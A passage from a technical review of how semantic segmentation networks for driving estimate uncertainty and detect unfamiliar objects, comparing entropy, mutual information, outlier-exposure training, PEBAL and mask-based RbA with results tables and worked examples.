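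| Network and images | Pixels wrong (%) | Pixels flagged (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN, Cityscapes | 5 | 29 | 17 | 97 | 93 |
| OneFormer, Cityscapes | 4 | 19 | 16 | 85 | 86 |
| DRN, Dark Zurich | 66 | 77 | 69 | 81 | 61 |
| OneFormer, Dark Zurich | 28 | 43 | 40 | 60 | 59 |

At night, entropy flagged DRN's errors with a precision of 69%. Flagging pixels at random would have had a precision of 66%, because DRN got about two thirds of the night pixels wrong. OneFormer's entropy did somewhat better relative to chance, with a precision of 40% against 28%. The paper describes the night-time precision and recall as good, but the AUROC, which isn't inflated by the number of errors, shows the decline more clearly.

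Heavy artificial noise had a similar effect on DRN, whose AUROC fell to 62%. OneFormer's fell only to 75%, so how much worse entropy gets at predicting errors depends on the network as well as on the shift.

The average for Cityscapes also hides large differences between classes. With a larger version of DRN, the AUROC was about 97% for sky and cars but 69% for fences and 65% for walls. Classes with low AUROC tend to be rare or small in the image. Walls and fences are also easy to mistake for each other or for buildings. A model that mislabels the whole surface would make errors away from any border, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

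### Border errors and whole-region errors

The two papers are compatible if entropy finds border errors and misses whole regions. Suppose that 200,000 of the 2,097,152 pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image lie in narrow strips along object borders, that 15% of these border pixels are wrong (30,000 errors), and that all other pixels are correct. Suppose also that border pixels always have higher entropy than the rest, but that entropy doesn't otherwise distinguish wrong pixels from correct ones.

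Rejecting the border strips then catches every error with 15% precision. The AUROC is about 96%. These invented numbers are close to DRN's real ones on Cityscapes, so a score that only found borders could look about as good as entropy does there.

If the network also confidently mislabels 50,000 pixels inside one large vehicle, rejecting the borders still catches the same 30,000 errors. Those are now 37.5% of the total, and AUROC falls to 65%. The entropy score works exactly as before, so the drop comes only from the changed mix of errors.

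On familiar images, the model labels most whole objects correctly, and the remaining errors gather at the borders. A shift in conditions probably adds large mislabelled regions, such as the sky in CARLA. High AUROC on a clear day is therefore weak evidence that entropy will predict errors in snow or darkness, and weaker still for unknown objects. It is also a poor measure of safety, because a car can usually tolerate a sidewalk edge that is two pixels out of place, but not a truck labelled as sky.

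This doesn't explain every result. The CARLA figures for softmax entropy stayed high even with the dark images included, perhaps because entropy rises somewhat across the whole image as the light fades. That would improve a pooled ranking, since darker images contain more errors. De Jorge and colleagues also found that newer networks ranked their errors better than older ones in bad weather, so the shift alone doesn't determine how well the ranking works.

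### Scoring regions instead of pixels

If border pixels are the problem, one remedy is to score each region as a whole and treat its border separately. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, do this without changing the segmentation network. They divide the predicted label map into segments, each a connected patch of one class. A pixel belongs to the interior $k_{in}$ of a segment $k$ if all eight of its neighbours are in the segment too, and otherwise to the border. The mean interior entropy is

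$$\bar{E}_{in}(k) = \frac{1}{|k_{in}|}\sum_{z \in k_{in}} E_z$$

where $E_z$ is the entropy at pixel $z$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method also computes the mean over the border and over the whole segment.

Separating border pixels from interior pixels matters because small segments have proportionally more border. A square of 10 by 10 pixels has 36 border pixels out of 100, but a square of 100 by 100 has only 396 out of 10,000. Suppose border pixels have an entropy of 0.5, and interior pixels have an entropy of 0.02 in a correct segment and 0.1 in a wrong one. The mean entropy is then 0.19 for a correct small square and 0.12 for a wrong large one. The correct segment looks worse when all pixels are averaged, but averaging only the interior pixels ranks the two correctly.

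Rottmann and colleagues tested the method on the Cityscapes validation images with two versions of DeepLabV3+. For the stronger version, mean entropy in a segment's interior had a correlation of −0.72 with how well the segment overlapped the annotation, compared with −0.44 for border entropy. The mean over the whole segment correlated almost as strongly as the interior mean, at −0.70. A simpler measure, based on the gap between the two largest probabilities, had a stronger correlation than any of these, at −0.85 in the interior.

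The team then combined 15 such measures, including segment size, with the segment's average class probabilities in a logistic regression to identify segments that don't overlap the annotated class at all. These made up about a quarter of the 45,194 segments.

| Measure (stronger network) | Mean entropy only | All measures |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for segments with no overlap (%) | 77.9 | 87.7 |
| Accuracy on the same task (%) | 76.3 | 81.9 |
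| Variation in overlap explained (%) | 49.0 | 75.0 |

Assuming that every segment overlaps would be 74.9% accurate, so mean entropy alone improves accuracy very little. With all the measures and the default threshold, the regression found about 60% of the false segments. The network's output clearly contains more information about errors than entropy captures, some of it in the shape and size of the regions.

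A planner can also use a rejected segment more easily than scattered rejected pixels. But the method can only assess segments that the network has predicted. If the network includes a 5,000-pixel crate in a 700,000-pixel road segment, there is no crate segment to reject, and the road segment still overlaps the true road almost perfectly. The tests used familiar Cityscapes scenes, so they don't show whether the regression, which learns from labelled examples, would still work at night.

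### Does disagreement predict errors better?

Mutual information is supposed to remove the ambiguity, because it subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average.

*Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti and Gal, 2018) added dropout to DeepLabV3+ and compared mutual information with entropy on Cityscapes. Entropy was high at the edges of people and cars, while mutual information was high inside objects that confused the network, such as the bonnet of the recording car, which is visible at the bottom of every image.

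They measured the scores on patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A patch counted as wrong if at most half of its pixels had the right label, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeded the average for the validation set. Their main measure is the share of patches that are either accurate and certain or wrong and uncertain. The last two columns below are calculated from the published values.

| Score | Wrong patches flagged (%) | Patches sorted correctly (%) | All patches flagged (%) | Precision (%) |
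|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no dropout | 71 | 66 | 38 | 18 |
| Entropy, with dropout | 90 | 79 | 29 | 28 |
| Mutual information, with dropout | 67 | 83 | 20 | 30 |

Mutual information scores best in the second column mainly because it flagged fewer patches. Only about 9% of the patches were wrong, so a score that flagged nothing would sort 91% correctly and beat every row of the table. Mutual information had about the same precision as entropy with dropout but caught far fewer errors. Because the two scores flagged different numbers of patches, the comparison doesn't show which ranks errors better.

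(Even the 9% is odd, because the network got only 4.7% of pixels wrong. The evaluation may have counted void regions, such as the bonnet, as errors. If so, part of what it measured was uncertainty on objects without a class.)

Dropout more clearly improved entropy itself as a predictor of errors, presumably because averaging several runs lowers confidence where they differ. Entropy also improved when Some and Namboodiri averaged predictions made at five image sizes. Its AUROC rose from 92.3% to 94.6% for SegFormer on Cityscapes, and from 59% to 70% for OneFormer on the night images.

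Mutual information computed from the same runs usually did worse than the averaged entropy. With dropout on Cityscapes, it had an AUROC of 85% for SegFormer and 67% for OneFormer, compared with 92% and 87% for entropy. This could be because most errors there come from ambiguity at borders, and mutual information subtracts the signal that predicts them. But on ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes, mutual information from different image sizes beat entropy by almost ten points for OneFormer, but not for SegFormer.

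Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test with *ValUES*, a framework that checks separately whether a score measures ambiguity, detects unfamiliar images and predicts failures. They trained a network on images from the computer game GTA and tested whether they could identify an image as coming from Cityscapes instead by summing its uncertainty. They tried an ensemble of five networks, dropout, and augmentation, which runs one network on flipped and noisy copies of the image.

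| AUROC for unfamiliar images (%) | Ensemble | Dropout | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Average entropy of the single predictions | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Mutual information | 90 | 51 | 94 |

Removing the ambiguity made a large difference with an ensemble or augmentation, but with dropout, mutual information was no better than guessing. Mutual information is therefore useful only if the runs differ in a way that depends on how familiar the image is.

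The test also favours mutual information because its ambiguity covers whole surfaces, which is rare in real labels. To create this ambiguity, Kahl and colleagues randomly relabelled five common classes. Road, for instance, became a second version of road a third of the time, so a network that has learned this perfectly has an entropy of 0.64 nats on every clear, familiar road pixel. In the team's artificial dataset of simple shapes, entropy and mutual information from an ensemble both reached 95% when there was no ambiguity. When the familiar images had blurred borders and the unfamiliar ones didn't, entropy fell to 50% and mutual information to 85%.

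Detecting an unfamiliar image is also a different task from finding errors. When Kahl and colleagues tested how well uncertainty measures identified badly segmented images, average entropy did better than mutual information on street scenes. Mutual information did better on lung scans, so the best measure depends on what causes the failures. They conclude that researchers should demonstrate both the separation and its benefit for each method.

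Mutual information can also be high at borders. On the lung scans, where human annotators disagreed mostly about the outlines of nodules, it matched their disagreement almost as closely as average entropy did. One possible reason is that networks can each predict a border with high confidence but place it a pixel or two apart. The pixels in between then have high mutual information, even though every predicted border may be accurate enough for driving.

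## Does training on unfamiliar pixels repair the confidence?

Retraining is a fairly direct test of the proposed causes. Engineers can keep the softmax, the ReLUs and the 19 classes, and only add training images of unfamiliar objects on which the network should be uncertain. If the network is still confident about other objects it has never seen, something in the softmax formula or the architecture must be causing that confidence. If it becomes uncertain, the formula alone is not the cause. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because retraining can work without removing the original cause.

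### A flat target for unknown objects

Outlier exposure adds images that contain none of the network's classes and sets a target of 1/19 for every class on their pixels. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, applied it to street scenes with a two-part loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\ln p_y\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\ln p_k\Bigr]$$

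The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The second part reaches its minimum of 2.94 when all 19 probabilities are equal, which is also when softmax entropy is highest.

If a network gives a sheep pixel a probability of 0.99 for road and splits the rest evenly among the other 18 classes, the second part of the loss is 7.10. Its gradient on each logit is $p_k - 1/19$, which is 0.94 for road and totals −0.94 for the other classes, so training lowers the road logit and raises the others. The 19 gradients sum to zero, as in standard training, so any improvement must come from the differences between logits, not their common level.

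The outliers came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The team removed every image that contained a Cityscapes object such as a person or a car, which left 46,751. They took a published DeepLabV3+ network and trained it for four more epochs, each with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and 297 random COCO images. The extra training therefore used fewer than 1,200 outlier images, and the team set $\lambda$ to 0.9 to make up for the small number.

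The two test sets were the original Lost & Found, with 1,203 images evaluated only on the road and the obstacles, and the 30 validation images of Fishyscapes Static. The team also retrained DualGCN, a weaker network. The table shows results before and after retraining, with softmax entropy as the score.

| Network and test set | Average precision (%) | False positive rate at 95% recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
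| DeepLabV3+, Lost & Found | 46 → 76 | 35 → 9 |
| DeepLabV3+, Static | 28 → 81 | 18 → 5 |
| DualGCN, Lost & Found | 36 → 51 | 30 → 12 |
| DualGCN, Static | 7 → 38 | 46 → 21 |

The median entropy of obstacle pixels on Lost & Found rose from 29% of the maximum to 59%, while that of road pixels stayed near zero. The same softmax, on top of the same layers, can evidently express uncertainty about objects that were in neither training set. (Some were close relatives. The COCO images include cats, for example, and the test images include dogs.)

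### Removing the false alarms

Retraining also raises entropy in some places where nothing is wrong. Chan and colleagues added a second step, which groups neighbouring high-entropy pixels into regions and uses logistic regression to decide which regions are false alarms. This step uses 83 measurements per region, including the mean and variance of the entropy and the region's size and position. It resembles the segment-level error prediction of Rottmann and colleagues.

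With an entropy threshold of 30% of the maximum, the retrained network produced 8,068 false regions on Lost & Found and missed 191 obstacles. The regression cut the false regions to 290 but raised the missed obstacles to 308. The next table shows the sum of false regions and missed obstacles for each combination at its best threshold, excluding thresholds low enough to reject too much of an ordinary Cityscapes scene.

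| | Entropy threshold only | With regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1,242 | 714 |
| Retrained network | 940 | 598 |

The paper's headline figure is a 52% drop, from 1,242 to 598, but the regression alone accounts for most of it. This is less impressive than it looks, because the regression was trained on other regions of the Lost & Found test set, and a car would have no labelled examples of the obstacles it was about to encounter. The count is also lenient, since an obstacle is considered found if one pixel touches it.

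### Why detection needs a reference

*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for using outliers. Defining an unfamiliar input as one with low probability density under the training data would require no outliers, but density depends on how the input is measured. Suppose a feature lies between 0 and 1 on 99% of familiar pixels and between 1 and 2 on the rest, spread evenly within each interval. The density is 0.99 in the first interval and 0.01 in the second. If we rescale the feature so that the second interval shrinks to 1/99 of its width, the two densities become equal, although no pixel has changed.

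Comparing the density with that of a second distribution, made up of outliers, removes the ambiguity. Rescaling the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But whoever picks the outliers partly decides what counts as unfamiliar.

The choice of outlier data can matter a lot. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk tried the void regions of Cityscapes, which standard training ignores, before turning to COCO. Retraining on void pixels made Cityscapes' own unlabelled objects easier to detect, but average precision on Lost & Found fell from 46% to 17% because entropy rose on many ordinary pixels too. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the void regions. Void training doesn't always backfire. An entry on the Fishyscapes leaderboard that used it reached 10.3% on Lost & Found, compared with 1.8% for plain softmax confidence, though COCO objects still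 worked far better.

### Outliers that need not resemble each other

Williams and colleagues took their outliers from ImageNet without using its labels. Their method changes how the encoder represents unfamiliar pixels and then trains a separate decoder to detect them.

To make the training images, the team pasted ImageNet crops into driving scenes and driving crops into ImageNet photographs. They also pasted some crops into images from the same source, so a pasted crop is not always an outlier. They blurred the joins, matched each crop's hue and brightness to the background it replaced, and randomly varied the colours of the whole image. They call this DomainMix.

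The encoder's features then enter a contrastive loss, which pulls some feature vectors together and pushes others apart. A small extra network, needed only in training, turns the features of each grid cell into a vector $z$ of 64 numbers. For two cells $a$ and $b$ that both show driving scenes, the loss is

$$\ell_{ab} = -\ln \frac{e^{z_a\cdot z_b/\tau}}{\sum_{c\neq a} m_c\, e^{z_a\cdot z_c/\tau}}$$

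where $c$ runs over all other cells in the batch, $\tau$ is a constant and $m_c$ is normally 1. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the two driving cells have a similarity $z_a \cdot z_b$ of 0.9, and the only other cell is an outlier with a similarity of 0.8 to $a$. The loss is 0.31. If training moves the outlier to a similarity of 0, the loss drops to 0.0001.

Outliers appear only in the denominator of the loss, as negatives. The loss pushes them away from driving scenes but never pulls them towards each other, because unrelated objects such as a banana and a banjo need not share features. It does pull all the known classes together, including road and sky. Williams and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this is a useful form of regularisation, and ordinary cross-entropy, trained at the same time, keeps the classes apart.

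Many ImageNet photographs contain trees, sky or cars, which the encoder should not learn to treat as outliers. The method therefore sets $m_c$ to zero for the 20% of outlier cells most similar to any driving cell. This must also discard some real outliers that resemble a known class, which are the most important ones for a car to detect.

The second stage trains only the detection decoder, which classifies each pixel as familiar or not, using a binary cross-entropy loss. Rejection then depends on this decoder's score instead of a softmax confidence over the 19 classes.

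### Pasted objects are easier than real mistakes

The first test used COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes and Berkeley DeepDrive images. The measure was the IoU between detected and true outlier pixels at each method's best threshold. A standard network with softmax confidence scored 0.16. The table shows the results of training with outliers, using either ordinary pasting or DomainMix.

| Training on outliers | Ordinary pasting | DomainMix |
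|---|---|---|
| Flat softmax target | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Separate decoder, binary loss only | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Separate decoder, contrastive loss first | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Only the first row tests the softmax itself. With suitable training, its detection score more than doubled from the standard 0.16, so the formula does not limit the score to 0.16. A separate decoder scored higher still, but only with DomainMix. With the binary loss, better pasting raised the score by 0.15, and the contrastive loss then added another 0.10.

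In the second test, Williams and colleagues checked whether rejecting pixels removes real segmentation errors. They used the 1,000 hardest images from WildDash, a collection of unusual driving scenes that no network had trained on, and measured mean IoU on the accepted pixels as coverage fell. By 60% coverage, the full method's accuracy had risen sharply to a level that the other methods reached only at 20% to 30% coverage. The paper reports an improvement of about 0.2 in IoU over the alternatives.

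Many of those alternatives did no better here than plain softmax confidence, although all of them had beaten it on pasted objects. How well a method finds a pasted sofa is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds a badly labelled wall. One likely reason is that most errors in WildDash are on familiar classes that look odd, and softmax confidence already catches some of them.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the baseline. The "hardest" images were the ones the baseline segmented worst, so any other network would probably have scored somewhat better on them even without rejection. The networks trained on DomainMix were also more accurate before any rejection, and a curve of mean IoU against coverage reflects both that advantage and the quality of the ranking. The sharp rise at 60% is therefore better evidence of a good ranking than the height of the curve.

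This paper is the source of the example in which the baseline confidently labels a pedestrian's shirt as sky. The full method still mislabels the pedestrian, but its detection decoder marks the area as unfamiliar, apparently because no training image showed a person so close. A rejection rule could use that mark to withhold the label.

### A separate head for outliers

The plain binary approach goes back to *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues, 2018), which trained a second network to tell driving scenes from ImageNet photographs. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2019) merged the two networks into one with two heads. One head assigns each pixel one of the 19 classes and learns only from familiar pixels. The other estimates the probability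 that a pixel is an outlier and overrides the first when that probability passes a threshold.

The last paper in the series, *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2021), compares this design with others on the same encoder. All the networks were trained on Vistas, a street dataset more varied than Cityscapes, and tested on WildDash images with animals pasted in. The columns show average precision for detecting the animals and mean IoU on the known classes.

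| Design | Average precision (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no outliers | 5.0 | 50.6 |
| Softmax confidence, flat target on outliers | 33.8 | 47.8 |
| Separate outlier head | 34.9 | 47.9 |
| Outliers as a twentieth class | 25.6 | 46.2 |
| A yes-or-no output for each class | 49.1 | 43.4 |

A softmax trained towards a flat target on outliers detects them about as well as a separate head built for the purpose. Their precision figures are too close to rank, since each varies by five to seven points between repetitions. In the 2019 paper, the separate head was five points ahead. Sharing features with segmentation also improved detection. A network trained only to detect outliers reached just 15.0% precision.

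Training with a flat target causes false alarms along borders between classes, where the softmax still has to be uncertain. A separate head can mark a border as familiar, but it tends to treat bad conditions as outliers, so it would withhold many correct labels when conditions shift. In the 2019 tests, overexposure cut mean IoU by 35% for the two-headed network and 24% for the flat-target network, and lens distortion cut it by 22% and 7%, respectively. Dark images hurt the flat-target network slightly more.

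Softmax confidence and the outlier head's score work well together because their errors differ. Bevandić and colleagues found that softmax confidence catches small obstacles, which are nearly all edge, but misses the interiors of large ones, where the outlier head does best. Multiplying the outlier probability by one minus the softmax confidence raised average precision on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images from 36.9% to 45.7%, but it also raised the false positive rate at 95% recall from 20% to 24%.

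### Learning to abstain

In the method called PEBAL, by Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, the network can abstain by putting probability on a twentieth class. At a familiar pixel with correct class $y$, the loss has roughly the form

$$-\ln\left(p_y + \frac{p_{20}}{a}\right), \qquad a = \Bigl(\ln \sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{z_k}\Bigr)^2$$

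so abstaining earns partial credit, and the penalty $a$ decides how much. The penalty comes from the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is the negative of the energy. At a pixel with a log-sum-exp of 12, the penalty is 144, and complete abstention costs 4.97. At a pixel with a log-sum-exp of 6, the penalty is 36 and abstention costs 3.58. A second loss pushes the log-sum-exp above 12 on familiar pixels and below 6 on outliers. The two parts reinforce each other, since lowering the log-sum-exp of an unfamiliar pixel also makes abstaining there cheaper. After training, the energy serves as the detection score.

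Unlike cross-entropy and the flat target, this loss changes when a constant is added to all 19 logits, so it gives their common level a meaning, as Malinin and Gales had wanted. If the main problem were that softmax discards this level, training it should bring a large improvement. Tian and colleagues tested the components separately on the original Lost & Found, with the same outliers each time. Maximising entropy gave an average precision of 69.0%. Training only the energy gave 70.2%, with a slightly worse false positive rate. Abstention with a fixed penalty gave 72.7%, and the combination gave 77.2%. The common level seems to contribute little by itself.

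PEBAL retrains only the final block of the segmentation network and freezes the rest. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, average precision was 4.6% with softmax confidence, 16.1% with energy but no retraining, and 58.8% with PEBAL. The frozen layers must already have contained much of the information that separates obstacles from their surroundings. But unlike a threshold on existing scores, the final block can compute new features from the frozen ones. It has 1.3 million parameters, while a single linear layer from 512 features to 19 logits has fewer than 10,000.

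The table compares the approaches on the hidden Fishyscapes test sets. Each cell gives average precision, followed by the false positive rate at 95% recall.

| Method | Lost & Found (%) | Static (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1.8 / 44.9 | 12.9 / 39.8 |
| Training on void pixels | 10.3 / 22.1 | 45.0 / 19.4 |
| Separate outlier head | 31.3 / 19.0 | 96.8 / 0.3 |
| PEBAL | 44.2 / 7.6 | 92.4 / 1.7 |

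### Does the network just detect pasting?

Most of these methods paste outliers into street scenes. A network can't learn where to draw the border between familiar and unfamiliar content if it never sees one in training. The separate head of Bevandić and colleagues had an average precision of 2.9% on pasted animals when it trained only on whole images, and 46.0% when training included pasted ones. But pasting may also teach the network to rely on cut edges, resizing and camera differences, which distinguish pasted outliers from the background but wouldn't help with a real crate.

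In their 2018 paper, Bevandić and colleagues tested whether their detectors were responding to the pasting itself by pasting in familiar objects, which a novelty detector should ignore. When the objects came from elsewhere in the same image, their best detector found the pasted pixels with an average precision of 19.7%, compared with 5.7% for softmax confidence. When they pasted objects from Vistas into Cityscapes images, the figures were 34.1% and 7.4%. The team concluded that the detector succeeded partly by recognising the pasting. Its average precision on real animals in Vistas images was 25.6%, far below the 78.6% on small pasted animals, but only eight images had real animals large enough to use.

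DomainMix addresses this objection directly by blurring the joins and pasting familiar crops as well as unfamiliar ones. Results on real photographs are more convincing evidence against it. The obstacles in Lost & Found physically stood on the road, so there is no pasting to detect, and PEBAL still raised average precision there from 1.8% to 44.2%. The separate head's 96.8% on Static is harder to interpret, because those test objects are pasted too. Its 31.3% on Lost & Found is a better guide, although smaller objects and a lower share of positive pixels also reduce that figure.

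### Dependence on the training images

A network trained on outliers might become uncertain only about things that resemble them. Tian and colleagues tested this by restricting the COCO classes they used as outliers. Average precision on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images was 53.6% with a single class, which could be as irrelevant as clocks or dining tables, and 57.9% with three quarters of the classes. Cutting the number of training images to 5% also made little difference. The network therefore doesn't need examples of everything that might be on a road. But PEBAL was still much weaker on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web images with more varied objects, where its average precision was 45.1% and its false positive rate 44.6%.

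Other details of the outliers matter more. The flat-target network of Bevandić and colleagues was trained on ImageNet patches that each covered 5% of the image. Its average precision on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images was 9.5%, barely above the 7.8% of a comparable network trained without outliers. Tian and colleagues report 41.3% on the same images for the retrained network of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk. The two networks also differ in architecture, so patch size can't explain the whole gap. For the separate head, though, varying the patch size between 0.1% and 10% of the image raised average precision from 25.4% to 36.9% and cut the false positive rate from 90% to 20%.

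The familiar images used in training can be an even bigger problem. When the 2018 detector learned to separate Cityscapes from ImageNet, it flagged 93.8% of the pixels in Vistas, a dataset of ordinary street scenes. All the Cityscapes images came from one camera setup, which the detector had apparently learned to recognise. With Vistas as the familiar set, it flagged only 0.01% of Cityscapes pixels. A detector trained on one city's clear days could thus reject nearly everything elsewhere, which would make it as useless to a planner as one that misses unfamiliar pixels.

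### The cost in segmentation accuracy

Training on outliers uses some of the network's capacity and can make it less accurate on the known classes. Mean IoU fell by about one point for DeepLabV3+ and four for the weaker DualGCN in the tests of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, and by almost three for both leading designs in the 2021 comparison. Mislabelled outliers account for some of the loss. When Bevandić and colleagues used whole ImageNet photographs as outliers, including the backgrounds, mean IoU was 43.7%. Using only the box around the main object raised it to 47.2%, with almost no effect on detection.

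PEBAL lost only 0.2 to 0.7 points, because most of the network stayed frozen. DomainMix even improved segmentation on the hard WildDash images, probably because its colour changes prepare a network for unusual conditions. So a serious loss of accuracy is avoidable, at least for a strong network.

### Is the flat target too flat?

More recently, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that the target of equal probabilities "over-softens" the outputs. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, but a target that treats all classes alike erases that relation. They derive an upper bound on the gap between the average confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images, and use it to argue that flattening the outputs too much narrows the gap.

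The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a lower upper bound on the gap doesn't mean that the gap itself is smaller. A network that fully reached the flat target on every unfamiliar image would have the lowest possible confidence on those images. If the flat target does harm, it must be because of what the network learns while training toward it, or how this carries over to outliers the network hasn't seen.

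Their remedy divides the network's logits by a temperature learned during training and uses the resulting prediction as the target. If the logits at an outlier are 6 for truck, 4 for car and 0 for the other 17 classes, a temperature of 4 gives targets of 0.19 for truck, 0.11 for car and 0.04 for each of the others. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. In each cell, the first number is for unfamiliar images similar to the familiar ones, and the second is for very different images.

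| Familiar images | No outliers | Flat target | Softened prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2 / 31.7 | 19.8 / 13.1 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8 / 58.7 | 30.7 / 54.8 | 30.1 / 46.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 54.8 / 35.4 | 52.6 / 35.2 | 50.8 / 33.1 |

The new target helped every time, but usually by only two or three points. The benefit of training on outliers varied far more. On the 200 ImageNet classes, a network trained on outliers with the flat target barely outperformed one trained without outliers.

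These networks classify whole images, so the effect on segmentation is a guess. In the truck example, the softened target has an entropy of 2.80 nats, compared with 2.94 for the flat target and 0.69 for a border pixel split evenly between two classes. An entropy threshold that separates unknown objects from borders would treat the softened and flat targets almost alike.

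## Do mask-based and vision-language segmenters avoid the problem?

A per-pixel softmax must divide all of a pixel's probability among its classes, even after training on outliers. Two newer kinds of segmenter loosen this constraint. Mask-based networks propose regions and classify each one, so a pixel can fall outside all of them. Vision-language networks compare the image with words, so engineers can add classes after training. Both detect unknown objects far better than per-pixel softmax confidence, but they usually have stronger encoders too, which may explain much of the improvement.

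### Regions first, classes second

Mask2Former, the network behind most of this work, has 100 learned vectors called object queries. Each query produces a mask, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the query's region. It also produces one set of class probabilities for the whole region, from a softmax over the 19 classes and a "no object" option. The score of class $k$ at a pixel adds up the contributions of all the queries:

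$$s_k = \sum_{n=1}^{100} P_{n,k}\, M_n$$

Here $M_n$ is the value of mask $n$ at the pixel and $P_{n,k}$ is the probability that region $n$ belongs to class $k$. A sigmoid maps each mask value to between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The mask values don't have to add up to one, so all 19 class scores can be close to zero.

Training pairs each class region in the annotation with one query. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) found in *RbA* that this makes queries specialise, so that a single query makes most of the confident predictions for each class. When they switched off every query except the specialist, IoU hardly changed for most classes and fell only for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. Each specialist therefore behaves roughly like a separate yes-or-no detector for its class.

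### Rejected by all

RbA, short for "rejected by all", treats a pixel as unknown if none of these detectors accepts it. It passes each class score through the tanh function, which maps positive numbers into the range from 0 to 1, then adds up the results and reverses the sign:

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} \tanh(s_k)$$

A value near zero is suspicious. The scores below are invented to show how the sum differs from the largest class score.

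| Pixel | Class scores | Largest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | Road 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.74 |
| Border | Road 0.50, sidewalk 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.92 |
| Cluttered background | Four classes at 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.79 |
| Crate | Road 0.10, car 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

The largest score makes the border and the background look suspicious, but RbA groups them with ordinary road. If we rescaled the crate's scores to sum to one, road would get 0.67, and the crate would look safer than the border.

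The overall level of these scores helps show whether a pixel belongs to any region, unlike the common level of the logits in a per-pixel network, because training lowers each mask's values outside its own region. But unless the mask loss includes void pixels, training has no examples of pixels that lie outside every region, so whether the total is low on an unfamiliar object such as a crate depends on how the masks generalise.

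Nayal and colleagues used a Swin-B transformer encoder. They also tried outlier training, in which they fine-tuned only 0.21% of the parameters on Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from 300 COCO images. The table gives average precision, then the false positive rate at 95% recall, both in percent. The softmax figures come from per-pixel networks.

| Test set | Softmax confidence | RbA, no outliers | RbA, with outliers |
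|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 28.0 / 72.0 | 86.1 / 15.9 | 90.9 / 11.6 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7 / 16.6 | 87.8 / 3.3 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| Road Anomaly | 20.6 / 68.4 | 78.5 / 11.8 | 85.4 / 6.9 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 6.0 / 45.6 | 61.0 / 10.6 | 70.8 / 6.3 |

Outlier training left mean IoU on Cityscapes almost unchanged, at 82.2%.

### Is it the score or the encoder?

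Most of the improvement remains if we replace RbA with an older score, max logit. Computed on the same Mask2Former without outlier training, max logit had an average precision of 77.3% on Road Anomaly and 58.5% on Lost & Found. RbA without outlier training scores only 1 to 2.5 points higher. The paper shows a larger gap because it compares RbA after outlier training with max logit without it. RbA does cut the false positive rate on Lost & Found from 22.1% to 10.6%.

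Changing the encoder while keeping RbA made a much bigger difference. None of these versions had outlier training.

| Encoder | Road Anomaly (%) | Lost & Found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 (convolutional) | 21.6 / 90.0 | 24.8 / 76.3 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 38.1 / 82.7 | 30.1 / 26.3 |
| MViT (transformer) | 57.2 / 85.8 | 47.8 / 59.8 |
| MixT (transformer) | 65.7 / 24.6 | 40.3 / 23.0 |
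| Swin-B (transformer) | 78.5 / 11.8 | 61.0 / 10.6 |

With a WideResNet-38, mask classification and RbA barely beat ordinary softmax confidence on Road Anomaly. With a ResNet-101, they raised average precision well above the 20.6% and 6.0% that softmax confidence reached in a per-pixel ResNet-101 network, although the false positive rate on Road Anomaly rose. So the mask design seems to help, but it needs a good encoder. This fits the overlapping-features explanation better than one that blames the softmax function, particularly since Mask2Former still classifies each region with a softmax. But a better encoder also produces better masks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of features.

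Nayal and colleagues kept only one of Mask2Former's nine decoder layers because extra layers improved the masks and mean IoU but worsened region classification and the detection of unknown objects. Sharper masks alone therefore don't explain the results.

### When a known region includes the obstacle

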